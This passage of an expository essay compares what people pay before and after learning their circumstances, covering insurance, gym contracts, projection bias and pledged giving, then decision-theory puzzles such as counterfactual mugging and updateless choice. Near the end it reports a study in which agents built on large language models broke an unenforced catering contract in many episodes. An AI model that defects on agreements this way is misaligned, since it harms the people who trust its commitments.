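In 1994, Neumann and Johannesson reported a survey about in vitro fertilization (IVF) with a 10 percent chance of producing a child. The 150 respondents who might have children said they would pay $17,730 on average for the treatment if they were infertile. If they did not yet know whether they were infertile, they would pay $865 for lifetime insurance that covered it. Neumann and Johannesson calculated that these answers amount to about $177,000 per birth for the treatment and $1.8 million per birth for the insurance.

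These figures imply that about one insured person in 200 would use the treatment, so later payments would average about $85 per person, a tenth of what people said they would pay in advance.

Theory predicts some gap in this direction. Johannesson showed that, for anyone averse to financial risk, the advance payment is at least as large as the average later payment if the treatment restores full health, because the treatment then removes a risk, as the roof repair did. The result is useful because patients are often easier to survey than potential insurance buyers. If patients' average payment, multiplied by the chance of falling ill, exceeds the cost of cover, the cover is worth buying.

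The bound can fail if patients remain partly ill and money does people more good when they are healthy. Suppose that a treatment is worth 120 to a patient with wealth of 200, but that money is afterwards only half as useful to them as to a healthy person. With a 0.4 chance of illness, the option price solves

0.4 × ½ ln(200 − OP) + 0.6 ln(200 − OP) = 0.4 × ½ ln 80 + 0.6 ln 200,

which gives about 40.9, less than the average later payment of 0.4 × 120 = 48. Paying in advance takes money from the healthy self, who has more use for it.

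Risk aversion can't easily explain a tenfold gap, though. Suppose a couple has the same logarithmic utility as the cautious opera buyer, and infertility would be as bad for them as losing $17,730. Even if that sum were nine tenths of everything they owned, they would pay in advance only about two and a half times the average of their later payments. A likelier explanation is that respondents had a different probability in mind. If they put their own chance of needing IVF at one in 20, the average of their later payments would be almost exactly $865, which would remove the gap. It therefore helps to estimate how likely you are to use this kind of cover before buying it.

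The $17,730 is also a prediction, since respondents were asked to imagine being infertile. *Assessment of the relationship between quality of life and willingness to pay* (2001) reports a mail survey of 86 women already in treatment for infertility, who were willing to pay an average of $10,277 (median $8,000) for IVF. The comparison is loose, because the surveys were years apart and the patients may already have spent a lot on treatment. But healthy people often misjudge how illness would affect them. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003) cites a study in which people without kidney disease rated life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients rated it at 0.56, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health).

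Healthy people may also underestimate what they would give to live longer with an illness, even when they overestimate how miserable it would make them. In another cited study, only 10 percent of healthy people said they would accept gruelling chemotherapy for three more months of life, compared with 42 percent of cancer patients.

Earlier health studies usually found that people would pay more in advance, but the studies also changed the method of payment. People at risk paid an insurance premium, while people who imagined being ill paid out of pocket. In *The Importance of Perspective When Eliciting Preferences for Health*, Olofsson, Hjalte and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this problem. They surveyed 513 Swedes about a better treatment for hepatitis C, a virus that can cause liver failure. One group said what they would pay while at risk of infection, and the other what they would pay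 if infected. The two groups' values per treatment were similar.

This is weak evidence that the timing makes no difference. Even when respondents were paying only for themselves, the groups paid in different ways, one through a premium and the other through a lump sum or a loan. The calculation also magnifies small differences in the premium. At the general population's risk of 20 infections per 100,000 people a year, one extra krona of premium adds 5,000 kronor to the value per treatment. The values ranged from 0.2 million to 38 million kronor across the survey's scenarios, so a moderate gap would have been hard to detect.

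### When news arrives before the insurance

The researchers decided what people knew in these surveys, but in a market people may learn about their risks before they can buy insurance. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that such news can make it impossible to get insurance that everyone would have wanted beforehand, because nobody can insure against an outcome that is already settled.

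Hendren (2021), in *Measuring Ex Ante Welfare in Insurance Markets*, illustrates the problem with an example in which people each have $30 and will lose between $0 and $10, with every amount equally likely. Before they know their losses, they are risk averse enough to pay $5.50 for full insurance. The insurance costs $5 per person to provide, so each person can gain 50 cents.

Now suppose everyone privately learns their own loss before deciding whether to buy. At a price of $5, only people who will lose more than $5 buy, and their losses average $7.50. If the insurer raises the price to $7.50, the remaining buyers' losses average $8.75. No price covers the insurer's costs, so the market disappears.

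An economist who measures willingness to pay at this point will find no loss of value. Someone who knows they will lose $8 would pay $8 for a policy that costs $8 to provide. The missing 50 cents is the policy's option value. As with the fund for the roofs, what people learn changes the terms for everyone else. If an insurer can use a test result, or other buyers will act on theirs, it makes sense to buy cover before taking the test.

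Real buyers usually know something about their health but not everything. Hendren studied this situation in Massachusetts's subsidized insurance market for people on low incomes, using estimates by Finkelstein and colleagues for people earning about $16,000 in 2011. The subsidy changed abruptly at certain incomes, and Finkelstein and colleagues used the resulting jumps in price to estimate how many people would buy at each price and what they would cost to insure.

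The usual measure, market surplus, adds up what buyers would pay and subtracts the cost of insuring them. Hendren adds the value of insurance against whatever people had already learned. Let s be the share of people with insurance and D(s) the price at which that share would buy. The extra value of raising s slightly is

EA(s) = s(1 − s) × (−D′(s)) × β(s),

where D′(s) is the slope of the demand curve and β(s) is how much more an additional dollar is worth to the insured than to the uninsured, as a proportion of its average value.

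Suppose half of the market has insurance and the state wants to raise the share to 51 percent.

1. The price of insurance, compared with going without, has to fall by about $34.
2. If people in the market bear the whole cost, the insured pay about $17 less and the uninsured about $17 more. This moves about $8.50 per person in the market.
3. The insured would have paid more for cover because they expect higher medical bills. From the difference in what the two groups would pay, and an assumed level of risk aversion, Hendren estimates that an extra dollar is worth about 34 percent more to the insured.
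4. The transfer is therefore worth about $2.90 per person to someone who doesn't yet know which group they will be in.

The additional buyers would pay $1,232 for cover that costs $1,438, so the expansion lowers market surplus by about $2.06 per person. But judged before people know what the cover is worth to them, it brings a net gain of about 85 cents.

| Measure | Best price | Share insured at that price | Gain per person at that price | Gain per person from a mandate |
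|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market surplus | $1,581 | 41% | $182 | −$45 |
| Ex ante, relative risk aversion of 1 | $1,509 | 43% | $199 | −$19 |
| Ex ante, relative risk aversion of 3 | $1,351 | 47% | $235 | $34 |
| Ex ante, Hendren's main estimate | $1,117 | 54% | $339 | $169 |

All the gains are measured against a market where nobody has insurance. In Hendren's main estimate, the price that maximizes ex ante welfare is about 30 percent below the one that maximizes market surplus. Requiring everyone to buy insurance lowers market surplus but raises ex ante welfare, though by less than the best price does.

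The main estimate assumes high risk aversion, equivalent to a coefficient of about 8.2 on the scale in the table. At a coefficient of 1, which corresponds to the cautious opera buyer's logarithmic utility, the mandate still does slight harm. The mandate becomes beneficial above about 1.7, a level Hendren considers plausible. The method also assumes that everyone is equally risk averse and that the insured and uninsured have similar incomes and access to cash. If some people go uninsured because they have no cash, an extra dollar may be worth more to them than to the insured, and the correction could reverse.

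Hendren uses people's later behaviour in Massachusetts to calculate what they would have chosen ex ante, before they knew what the good was worth to them. Nobody actually made that choice. Readers who distrust hypothetical choices can interpret the calculation differently. If the risks average out across the population and people's expectations are correct, the ex ante measure equals the average welfare of actual people. The additional gain comes from moving money to people who need it more.

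The measures can differ without anyone having made a mistake. A healthy person who refuses to pay $1,117 in the autumn may well have been willing to support that price before knowing they would be healthy, so the refusal is weak evidence of what the insurance was worth to them earlier.

### Members who pay for visits they don't make

Gym members provide better evidence of mistakes because researchers can compare their actual visits with what they paid for. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. At two of the clubs, a person could pay a flat fee of $70 to $85 a month or buy ten visits for $100. A member with reasonable expectations should choose the flat fee only if it costs no more than $10 per expected visit.

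Members on the full-price monthly contract went 4.36 times a month in their first six months and paid $17.27 per visit. Eighty percent would have saved money by paying for each visit. Over their whole membership, members spent $1,423 on average, $614 more than the same visits would have cost with ten-visit passes. The 80 percent figure alone would not prove that they chose badly, because a purchase that usually disappoints can still be a good deal on average, like the opera ticket at 40.

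Members seem to have overestimated how often they would go. DellaVigna and Malmendier interviewed 48 people in a Californian shopping mall, and the gym-goers among them expected to make an average of 9.5 visits in the following month. Members in the club records averaged 4.17. At $10 a visit, 9.5 visits would cost $95, which is more than the flat fee, but 4.17 visits would cost only about $42, which is less. The interviews and the records covered different people, so the comparison can't show how wrong any one member was.

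Some members may have had a good reason to pay more, since a flat fee makes each further visit free, which could help people who know they lack willpower. When DellaVigna and Malmendier told the people in the mall to assume five visits a month, 18 of the 48 still preferred a $70 monthly contract to ten-visit passes. But a wish to commit does not explain why members expected to go so often, or why they waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit before cancelling, a delay that cost them $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency is the simplest explanation, though they say pressure from sales staff could account for most of the findings.

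Members who chose the annual contract made no significant loss over their whole membership. Their contract ended automatically, whereas the monthly one continued until the member cancelled. Monthly members paid more for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17 percent more likely to be enrolled after 14 months. The right to cancel is worth less to a person who is slow to use it, so someone deciding whether to pay in advance should check what happens if they do nothing. They should also predict their attendance from last year's, if they have a record of it.

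### Judging future tastes by today's

People can also misjudge a purchase because of how they feel when they make it. Loewenstein and colleagues call this projection bias. People understand the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the size of the change. If s′ is a person's present state and s a future one, their prediction of the utility they will get from consuming c is

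ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

The number α ranges from 0, for a person who predicts their future tastes perfectly, to 1, for a person who expects their tastes not to change.

In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues review, Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Some chose when hungry and others just after lunch, and some would receive the snack when hungry and others when full.

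| State when choosing | Chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be hungry | Chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

Workers allowed for how hungry they would be the following week, but their present hunger also affected their choice. They had been hungry and full many times before, but this experience had not eliminated the effect.

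An experiment with coffee mugs suggests how large the bias is. On average, owners wanted $6.37 for their mugs and non-owners would pay $1.85. Owners guessed that non-owners would pay $3.93, and non-owners guessed that owners would ask $4.39. Each guess was a little under halfway from the true figure to the guesser's own valuation, which corresponds to an α of about 0.45. The participants were predicting other people's valuations, so α could be different when people predict their own future tastes.

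Suppose the opera buyer's taste varies with their mood. A season would be worth 100 to them if they were always in the mood for opera and 20 if they never were. They are in the mood 40 percent of the time, so it is worth 52. With an α of 0.45, they will estimate its value at 0.55 × 52 + 0.45 × 100 = 73.6 on a keen day and at 37.6 on an indifferent one. At a price of 60, they should never buy, but they will if tickets are on sale on a keen day. The chance of that is 40 percent if tickets are on sale for one day, and about 92 percent if they are on sale for five days and the buyer's mood each day is independent.

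Loewenstein and colleagues show more generally that repeated chances to buy a durable good lead people to buy too much, because people who wrongly hold back can buy later but usually can't undo a mistaken purchase. They suggest this also contributes to unused gym memberships, because people join when they feel enthusiastic about exercise. They attribute delays in cancelling to problems of self-control instead. If a taste grows slowly, the same bias makes people buy too little, and a free trial can help.

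In a study of real catalog orders for winter clothing, *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) found that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the day they ordered it was 30°F colder. Customers who correctly predicted how often they would need a warm coat would have no obvious reason to return more of the coats they ordered on cold days. The effect is fairly small, but it leaves out mistakes that customers didn't bother to correct by returning the item.

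Buchheim and Kolaska study advance tickets for an outdoor cinema, where the weather on the day of the order has no effect on how pleasant the film will be. They note that this weather might influence orders by making some possibilities more noticeable, as well as by distorting people's predictions of their own tastes. In either case, buyers can protect themselves by setting a limit on an ordinary day and waiting a day or two before going above it. Laws that let customers cancel within a few days have a similar effect, and they give sellers less reason to work up customers' enthusiasm.

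### Promising part of a prize

In all of these cases, people knew more at the later moment or were in a different state. Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018), in *Ex-ante Commitments to “Give if you Win” Exceed Donations After a Win*, removed most of the practical differences between the two moments. In five experiments with 1,363 participants, some people decided how much of a small lottery prize they would give to charity if they won, while others decided just after learning that they had won. The advance promises were binding, and everyone learned the lottery result almost immediately.

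If people care only about outcomes, the timing should not matter. Let p be the chance of winning, w the income of a winner, ℓ the income of a loser and g the gift. A person who decides in advance maximizes

p·u(w − g, g) + (1 − p)·u(ℓ, 0).

The gift does not appear in the second term, and p only scales the first. So the best gift maximizes u(w − g, g), which is also the gift a winner would choose.

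Yet people were 23 percent more likely to give when they decided in advance, and they gave 25 percent more. Gifts rose by 3.8 percentage points as a share of the prize, which implies an increase from about 15 to about 19 percent. Giving was higher with advance decisions in all five experiments, although the difference was significant at the 1 percent level in only two and at the 10 percent level in a third. The difference was largest in an online experiment with non-students, where gifts nearly doubled, and it was small among students.

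Kellner and colleagues consider two explanations. A winner may already think of the money as theirs and feel the gift as a loss, or people may make promises partly to show others or themselves that they are generous. A promise that might never have to be paid is weaker evidence of generosity, so it has to be larger to be convincing. If so, people should also promise more when their income is certain but the charity might not collect. An earlier version of the work, *Giving and Probability* (Kellner, Reinstein and Riener, 2015), reported this pattern among men. The later paper reports that uncertain collection had no effect in the laboratory, which weakens the case for signalling.

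The gap between what donors promise and what they later give is harder to justify as rational than the gap in health insurance. A donor who promises a share of a prize has already allowed for winning, so winning gives them no new reason to keep more of it. But if they value the promise for its own sake, they may promise more than they would later give without being inconsistent. The experiments cannot show which amount better reflects what donors want. Either way, people who make a conditional pledge can expect to feel less generous when the money arrives.

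The promises were binding, so the experiments also do not show how many people would have kept them voluntarily. Kellner and colleagues cite conflicting evidence from donors who could change their minds. In a field experiment by Breman, people who agreed to increase their regular donations at a later date rarely backed out. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found that people also promised more when they could pay later, but that many broke their promises.

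## Keeping to the payment after learning it was a bad deal

Most of Breman's donors kept a promise they were free to break, but many of Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's donors broke theirs. Decision theorists disagree about which group had the better reasons. Part of the disagreement comes from treating three different situations as one. The opera ticket example helps to separate them.

In one of these cases, the late bill, the buyer already knows that they love opera, so the ticket is worth 100 to them, but they have no money until the spring. A friend will give them the ticket now if the friend expects to be paid 40 after the final performance. The arrangement leaves the buyer 60 better off. But by the time the bill arrives, they have heard every opera, and paying only makes them 40 poorer.

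The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem. The hitchhiker's car has broken down in the desert, and they offer a passing stranger a large reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The hitchhiker cannot lie convincingly and never does anything they expect to be worse for them. They know they won't pay once they are home, and the stranger sees this in their face and drives off. On the reference page *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the reward is $1,000 and the stranger need only be fairly good at reading faces. If the hitchhiker values their life at $1,000,000, being someone who pays is worthwhile as long as it makes a rescue a tenth of a percentage point more likely.

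In the bad bargain, the buyer does not yet know whether they like opera. They promise to take the ticket for 40, and the friend buys it because they trust the buyer to pay either way. Then the buyer goes to the rehearsal and learns that the ticket is worth only 20 to them. They can pay and collect it, which leaves them 20 worse off, or leave the friend with a ticket nobody wants. The promise was worth 12 to the buyer on average when they made it.

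In the conditional gift, the friend gives the buyer a free ticket if the buyer turns out to like opera, but only if the friend has predicted that the buyer would pay 15 for nothing after turning out to dislike it. Being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 15 = 31. The buyer who dislikes opera receives no ticket, has made no promise, and may be hearing about the arrangement for the first time.

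The conditional gift has the same structure as the thought experiment that Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfect predictor that never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. It would have given you $10,000 after heads, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But you hear about the game only after the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying, and you will never meet Omega again.

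| | Late bill | Bad bargain | Conditional gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer gets for paying or has already had | A season worth 100 | A ticket worth 20 | Nothing |
| Cost of paying instead of refusing | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Average gain from being someone who pays | 60 | 12 | 31 |

### Who pays

A follower of causal decision theory judges an act by what it will cause. In all three situations the friend has already acted, so paying would only cause a loss of 40, 20 or 15, and the follower refuses. A follower of evidential decision theory, who also counts what an act indicates, refuses as well. The buyer with the late bill has already received the ticket, and the other two buyers already know that they dislike opera, so paying can't indicate anything good.

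The exception is when Omega predicts your answer by simulating you in detail. You may then be the simulation, and your answer may decide whether the real you gets $10,000. The reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of either theory who take this possibility seriously can end up paying.

Both would have liked to commit themselves beforehand. A sophisticated chooser, in Robert Strotz's sense, predicts what they will want later and picks the best plan that they will actually carry out. If they could buy a binding contract early enough, a risk-neutral buyer would pay up to 60 for one in the late bill, 12 in the bad bargain and 31 in the conditional gift. Without a contract, the buyer expects to refuse to pay, the friend expects this too, and there is no deal. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) argues for sophisticated choice in research and policy,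 where people often want to abandon the rule that looked best beforehand once they have seen their data. It favours credible rules, which remain optimal whatever the data show. This is good advice when the data do not depend on the rule, but here the friend's offer depends on the buyer's plan, and the only credible plan, which is to refuse, earns nothing.

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then carries it out because they adopted it. They pay the late bill and keep the bad bargain, but in the conditional gift case they pay only if they had made a plan about it before learning that they dislike opera. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) gives the commercial version of this reasoning, which is that committing to comply with contracts is rational because other people will then sign them with you.

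David Gauthier's constrained maximizer keeps agreements with people they expect to do the same, even when cheating would leave them better off, because others offer better bargains to someone with that disposition. Such a buyer pays the late bill and keeps the bad bargain. In 1994 Gauthier proposed a stricter test, under which a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. Paying the late bill passes this test because the buyer still ends up 60 ahead, but keeping the bad bargain fails because the buyer ends up 20 behind. Neither version gives a buyer who never agreed to anything a reason to pay in the conditional gift.

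Meacham's cohesive decision theory, presented in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), does not require an earlier plan. Its followers do whatever they would have bound themselves to do at the outset, even if they never considered the matter. Followers of its evidential version pay in all three situations, as do followers of updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

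Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach the same result by another route. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. A friend who predicts the buyer well has in effect already worked out the same function, much as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. The buyer should therefore choose the output with the best results, including those that come through the friend's prediction. Someone who reasons this way doesn't need to make contracts with themselves, because they can adopt the best disposition on the spot. They pay the late bill, and they also pay in the other two situations if they weigh the results by the odds that held before the rehearsal.

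| Approach | Late bill | Bad bargain | Conditional gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal or evidential decision theory | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Sophisticated choice | Refuse, unless bound | Refuse, unless bound | Refuse, unless bound |
| Resolute choice | Pay | Pay | Pay only if they had planned to |
| Constrained maximization | Pay | Pay, or refuse on the 1994 test | Refuse |
| Cohesive, updateless or functional decision theory | Pay | Pay | Pay |

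### Choosing a policy from the prior

A policy, π, is a complete list of what a person would do after each thing they might observe. Let P be their prior, and let u(w) be the utility of outcome w. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer who has observed o picks the act a that maximizes

Σ P(w | o, a) u(w).

An updateless chooser picks the policy that maximizes

Σ P(w | π) u(w),

and then does what that policy prescribes for o. In the conditional gift, the policy of paying scores 31 and the policy of refusing scores 0. For someone who has updated on disliking opera, the act of paying scores −15 and refusing scores 0.

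Under Wei Dai's original rule, you chose each act separately, though you still judged it from the prior. Choosing separately turned out to be a mistake. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows you the result and offers you $10 or $20, but you get nothing if you would have chosen differently after the other result. If you expect that you would have taken the $10 after the other result, you do best to take it now, and you miss the $20. You can avoid this by deciding at the outset what to do after each result, and Dai amended the rule in 2010 to choose whole policies in this way.

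Updateless choosers do use what they learn. Suppose the friend in the bad bargain would have bought the ticket for anyone who promised to pay. Paying only if you like opera is then the best policy, worth 0.4 × 60 = 24 instead of 12. An updateless buyer who cared only about the ticket and the money would therefore break the promise after learning that they disliked opera. This makes the rule a poor basis for promise-keeping in general, because it supports keeping only those promises that other people would not have accepted from someone likely to break them.

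Paying can be the better policy even if the friend sometimes misjudges who would pay. In the bad bargain, it is better if someone who would refuse is less than half as likely to get an offer as someone who would pay. In the late bill, they must be less than 60 percent as likely. In the conditional gift, the friend must be at least 22.5 percentage points more likely to give the ticket to someone who would pay. In Omega's case, a difference of one percentage point is enough because the prize is so large.

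### The argument for paying

The conditional gift is the hardest of the three to defend, so it shows most clearly what the argument needs.

1. Before learning their taste, the buyer expects to gain 31 if they are someone who would pay, and nothing if they are not.
2. The friend responds only to what the buyer would do, and not to how the buyer reaches the decision.
3. If the buyer could have bound themselves to pay before the friend made the prediction, doing so would have been rational.
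4. The buyer has since learned that they dislike opera, but they still have the same aims.
5. If it would have been rational to bind yourself to an act, and your aims are the same, it is rational to perform the act without being bound.
6. So the buyer should pay.

Some causal decision theorists object that a predictor like this rewards irrationality, and that anyone can invent a predictor who rewards a silly rule. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one who rewards people for always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. They reply that this predictor bases the reward on how people decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor bases it only on what they choose, and anyone can make the rewarded choice. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that the reward is available to everyone. Whether it is rational to make that choice depends on whether an act you would rationally bind yourself to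 do is still rational when nothing binds you.

Parfit rejected that step. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot your children unless you open the safe, and you take a drug that makes you temporarily insane so that threats no longer work on you. Taking the drug is rational. The mad things you then do are still irrational, even though it would be a mistake to take an antidote while the robber is in the house. A defender of paying can answer that most of those acts are side effects that do nothing to drive the robber away, whereas in the conditional gift the friend had to foresee the payment itself. This answer weakens the analogy but does not prove that the payment is rational.

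Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defended the standard theories in another way in 2004. Satan offers Eve infinitely many slices of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and being expelled from Eden is worth −10. She will be expelled if she accepts infinitely many slices. Each slice is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred slices, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she loses because she cannot bind herself, not because her decision theory is wrong.

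Meacham answers that this amounts to saying she would be fine in some other situation. It would be a good excuse if every decision rule led to disaster for people who can't bind themselves, but cohesive decision theory doesn't. Meacham concedes that such rules also have odd results. Under the evidential version, you should leave the $1,000 in one of Newcomb's boxes even if both boxes are transparent and you can see the million in the other.

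A more recent argument concerns stability. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that someone who chooses a whole policy from their prior never strictly prefers a policy of altering their own future choices, provided that their results depend only on how they behave. Followers of causal and evidential decision theory often would prefer to alter theirs, as the sophisticated buyer's demand for contracts shows. Demski and colleagues do not find their theorem very satisfying, because it relies on a single calculation that fixes every choice in advance, and no realistic agent could decide that way. Stability is also a limited recommendation, because updateless choosers approve of their plans as judged by their own prior, and a stubborn person with a bad prior could do the same.

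### Knowing that you have lost

The most natural objection is that the disappointed buyer no longer has a 40 percent chance of the good case. The figure of 31 is an average over both cases, and the buyer now knows they are in the bad one. If they pay the 15, only the friend will benefit.

Meacham replies that this begs the question. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by your current beliefs, then it is unreasonable to be guided by earlier ones, but that is the view in dispute. The reply is correct, but the same complaint applies to the other side. Someone who argues that people who pay do better on average is counting a case that the objector considers irrelevant.

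Defenders have a variant that avoids this stalemate. Suppose the friend asks for 15 whatever the buyer's taste turns out to be, then gives the buyer 100 in cash if they would also have paid with the opposite taste. A buyer who would pay with either taste ends up 85 ahead, while one who would refuse with either gets nothing. So what you would have done in a case that never arose can affect how well you actually do. In the conditional gift, however, the disappointed buyer gets nothing back, so the variant doesn't show that they should pay.

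The objection is much weaker against the late bill. That buyer has already attended a season of opera because they are someone who pays, so the case for paying doesn't depend on a self who never existed. In the bad bargain, the disappointed buyer had a real chance of gaining 60, and a real friend will lose money if they refuse. In the conditional gift, the whole benefit goes to a possible self. Demski and colleagues compare updateless choice to maximizing the total welfare of your possible selves, and a buyer who cares only about their actual self can decline to take part.

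Such a buyer can still pay the late bill without contradicting themselves. They can judge policies using everything they know about their own taste, while allowing for the friend's response to the policy. For someone who knows they love opera, paying the late bill scores 60 and refusing scores 0. For someone who knows they dislike it, paying scores −20 in the bad bargain and −15 in the conditional gift, so they refuse both. Gauthier's 1994 test gives the same answers. The drawback of this compromise is that, before the rehearsal, the buyer misses an average gain of 12 in one situation and 31 in the other if the friend can see how they reason.

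### Which prior to use

The updateless verdict also depends on r, the prior probability of liking opera. Keeping the bad bargain is the better policy only if 60r exceeds 20(1 − r), that is, if r is above 0.25. In the conditional gift, r must be above about 0.13. A buyer who dislikes musicals, and so had only a 0.1 chance of liking opera, should refuse both. The verdict on the late bill does not depend on r, because the buyer in that case already knew their taste.

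It is not obvious which probabilities count as the prior. The figure of 0.4 already reflects evidence, such as what the buyer knows about people like themselves. Someone who uses that evidence but ignores the rehearsal needs a reason to treat the two differently. Meacham considers using the first beliefs a person ever had, which seems arbitrary, or the beliefs they ought to have if they had no evidence. Another possibility is the initial beliefs of an ideal person in the same situation. None of these would give a definite chance of liking opera without much more argument. A more practical choice is the buyer's beliefs when the friend was deciding whether to make the offer, since that is when a commitment would have been useful. But a buyer who first hears of the conditional gift after the rehearsal was not considering any offer at that time, so they have to reconstruct what they would have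 thought.

A broad prior creates another difficulty. A reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega turns up with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only if 4,950(1 − p) exceeds 10,000p, so p must be below about 0.33. Meeting Omega rather than No-mega doesn't remove the difficulty, because an updateless chooser set their policy before either one appeared. A better reply, from other readers, is that imaginary meddlers with opposite tastes are about equally likely and cancel out. In ordinary life, people who reward reliability are far more common than people who reward default, so they don't need to cancel.

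Demski (2024), in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, doubts that a prior will always be so well behaved. Suppose yours gave a 50 percent chance to a world run by lizards who richly reward people for refusing requests like Omega's. The updateless rule may then require you to refuse on Earth, where there are no such lizards. A committed updateless chooser would say that the prior gives them a good reason to refuse. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior may not actually be good. People need broad priors to learn about the world, and a broad prior will inevitably give some probability to nonsense.

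In another of Demski's examples, Omega comes back every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 every week instead. The updateless calculation is the same each week, so if you should pay once, you should keep paying. By the hundredth week you have paid $10,000 because of a possibility you ruled out almost two years ago. Demski suspects that many people would grow more doubtful as the weeks went by, and sketches a rule under which a person eventually takes every fact into account.

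### What it costs to stop learning

Free information can leave a buyer who updates worse off. If the friend in the bad bargain knows that the buyer will go to the rehearsal and back out if it bores them, the friend won't make the offer, and the buyer loses 12 on average. The buyer would do better to stay at home and pay before finding out. An updateless buyer can go to the rehearsal without losing the offer, because the friend knows that this buyer will pay even if it bores them.

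In 2024 Martín Soto described a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. If your behaviour depends on what you learn, other people can influence you through what you learn. Fixing your behaviour early makes them work around you, but you then rely on whatever you believed at the time. Learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on doesn't avoid the trade-off, because that decision would itself depend on what you had learned.

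The game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other, shows both sides of the trade-off. Suppose Alice gains 10 if only the other driver swerves, loses 10 if only she does, and loses 100 in a crash. An ordinary opponent can predict her policy, and will swerve if she is certain to stand firm but stand firm if she would swerve. A reckless opponent never swerves. If q is the chance that her opponent is reckless, standing firm is the better policy when 10(1 − q) − 100q > −10, which means q is below about 0.18.

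Suppose Alice commits to standing firm without ever having thought of reckless drivers, and then sees the other car keep coming. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), written with the commitments of future AI systems in mind, compares two ways she might respond. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new idea and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of reckless drivers at the start, and follows the best policy under that prior. If she decides she should have assigned a 50% chance to the other driver being reckless, she swerves.

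An ordinary opponent who understands this can exploit her by continuing to drive, which gives her the idea of a reckless opponent and makes her give way. The paper shows that no version of updateless choice can always follow the best policy by the revised prior and also be safe from this trick. It recommends following the best policy and accepting that others may sometimes take advantage. That seems right when the alternative is a crash, though an agent who often faces manipulative opponents might reasonably decide otherwise.

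Demski extends open-mindedness beyond possibilities a person had overlooked to include uncertainty about which prior is correct. People do not know their own priors precisely and can discover that the one they were using was a poor guide. On this view, a buyer who turns out to dislike opera should not abandon the plan for that reason alone, but may abandon it after learning that 0.4 was a bad estimate.

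That distinction is hard to maintain, because disliking opera is itself evidence about the estimate. Suppose the buyer arrived at 0.4 because they couldn't tell whether they were more like people with a 0.7 chance of enjoying opera or people with a 0.1 chance. If they then dislike it, the odds are three to one that they were like the second group, and their revised estimate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.25. At 0.25, the bad bargain had an expected value of zero. With slightly less favourable numbers, every disappointed buyer could conclude that the promise had been a mistake, and a friend who foresaw this would never make the offer. A buyer who wants to be trusted should therefore revise the original estimate only for reasons they would have accepted just as readily if they had loved the opera.

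A more ordinary problem with updateless choice is that people may fail to carry out the best plan. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who would enjoy the company at a bar but expects to drink if they go. Cohesive decision theory recommends the best policy, which is to go and stay sober, whereas a sophisticated chooser stays home. Before relying on a resolution to pay, a buyer should consider how often they have kept such resolutions.

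### When a contract settles the matter

None of this matters much if refusing costs more than paying. A penalty above 40 is enough to make paying the late bill the better choice, and the same is true of a penalty above 20 for the bad bargain and above 15 for the conditional gift. Nesov makes the same point about Omega. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 unless you paid the $100. Followers of every approach in the table would then pay. They would also have signed the contract if offered it early enough, though how early depends on the theory. Once Omega has finished studying you, a follower of causal decision theory sees no point in signing, because the contract can no longer affect the prediction. A follower of evidential decision theory will still sign until they learn how the coin landed.

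Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues list repeated dealings, reputation and arbitration as other ways to make compliance worthwhile for each party. They also had agents based on large language models negotiate a catering contract and carry it out over several weeks, with nothing to enforce it. Against cooperative partners, the agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of episodes, and did so just as consistently when the contract was easier to fulfil. When the researchers told the agents not to cheat or described institutional incentives against cheating, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but the agents also earned significantly less.

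Courts, deposits or reputations give people a reason to pay for most purchases, so an opera buyer will rarely need a theory of rational choice to know whether to pay. Of the three cases, the late bill is the most likely to arise without any of these, since people often do favours for someone who could easily fail to return them. The conditional gift is the hardest to cover with a contract, because a buyer who first hears of it after the rehearsal already knows that they are the one who would have to pay, and so has no reason to agree to a penalty.

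## Whether an agreement you would have made can bind you

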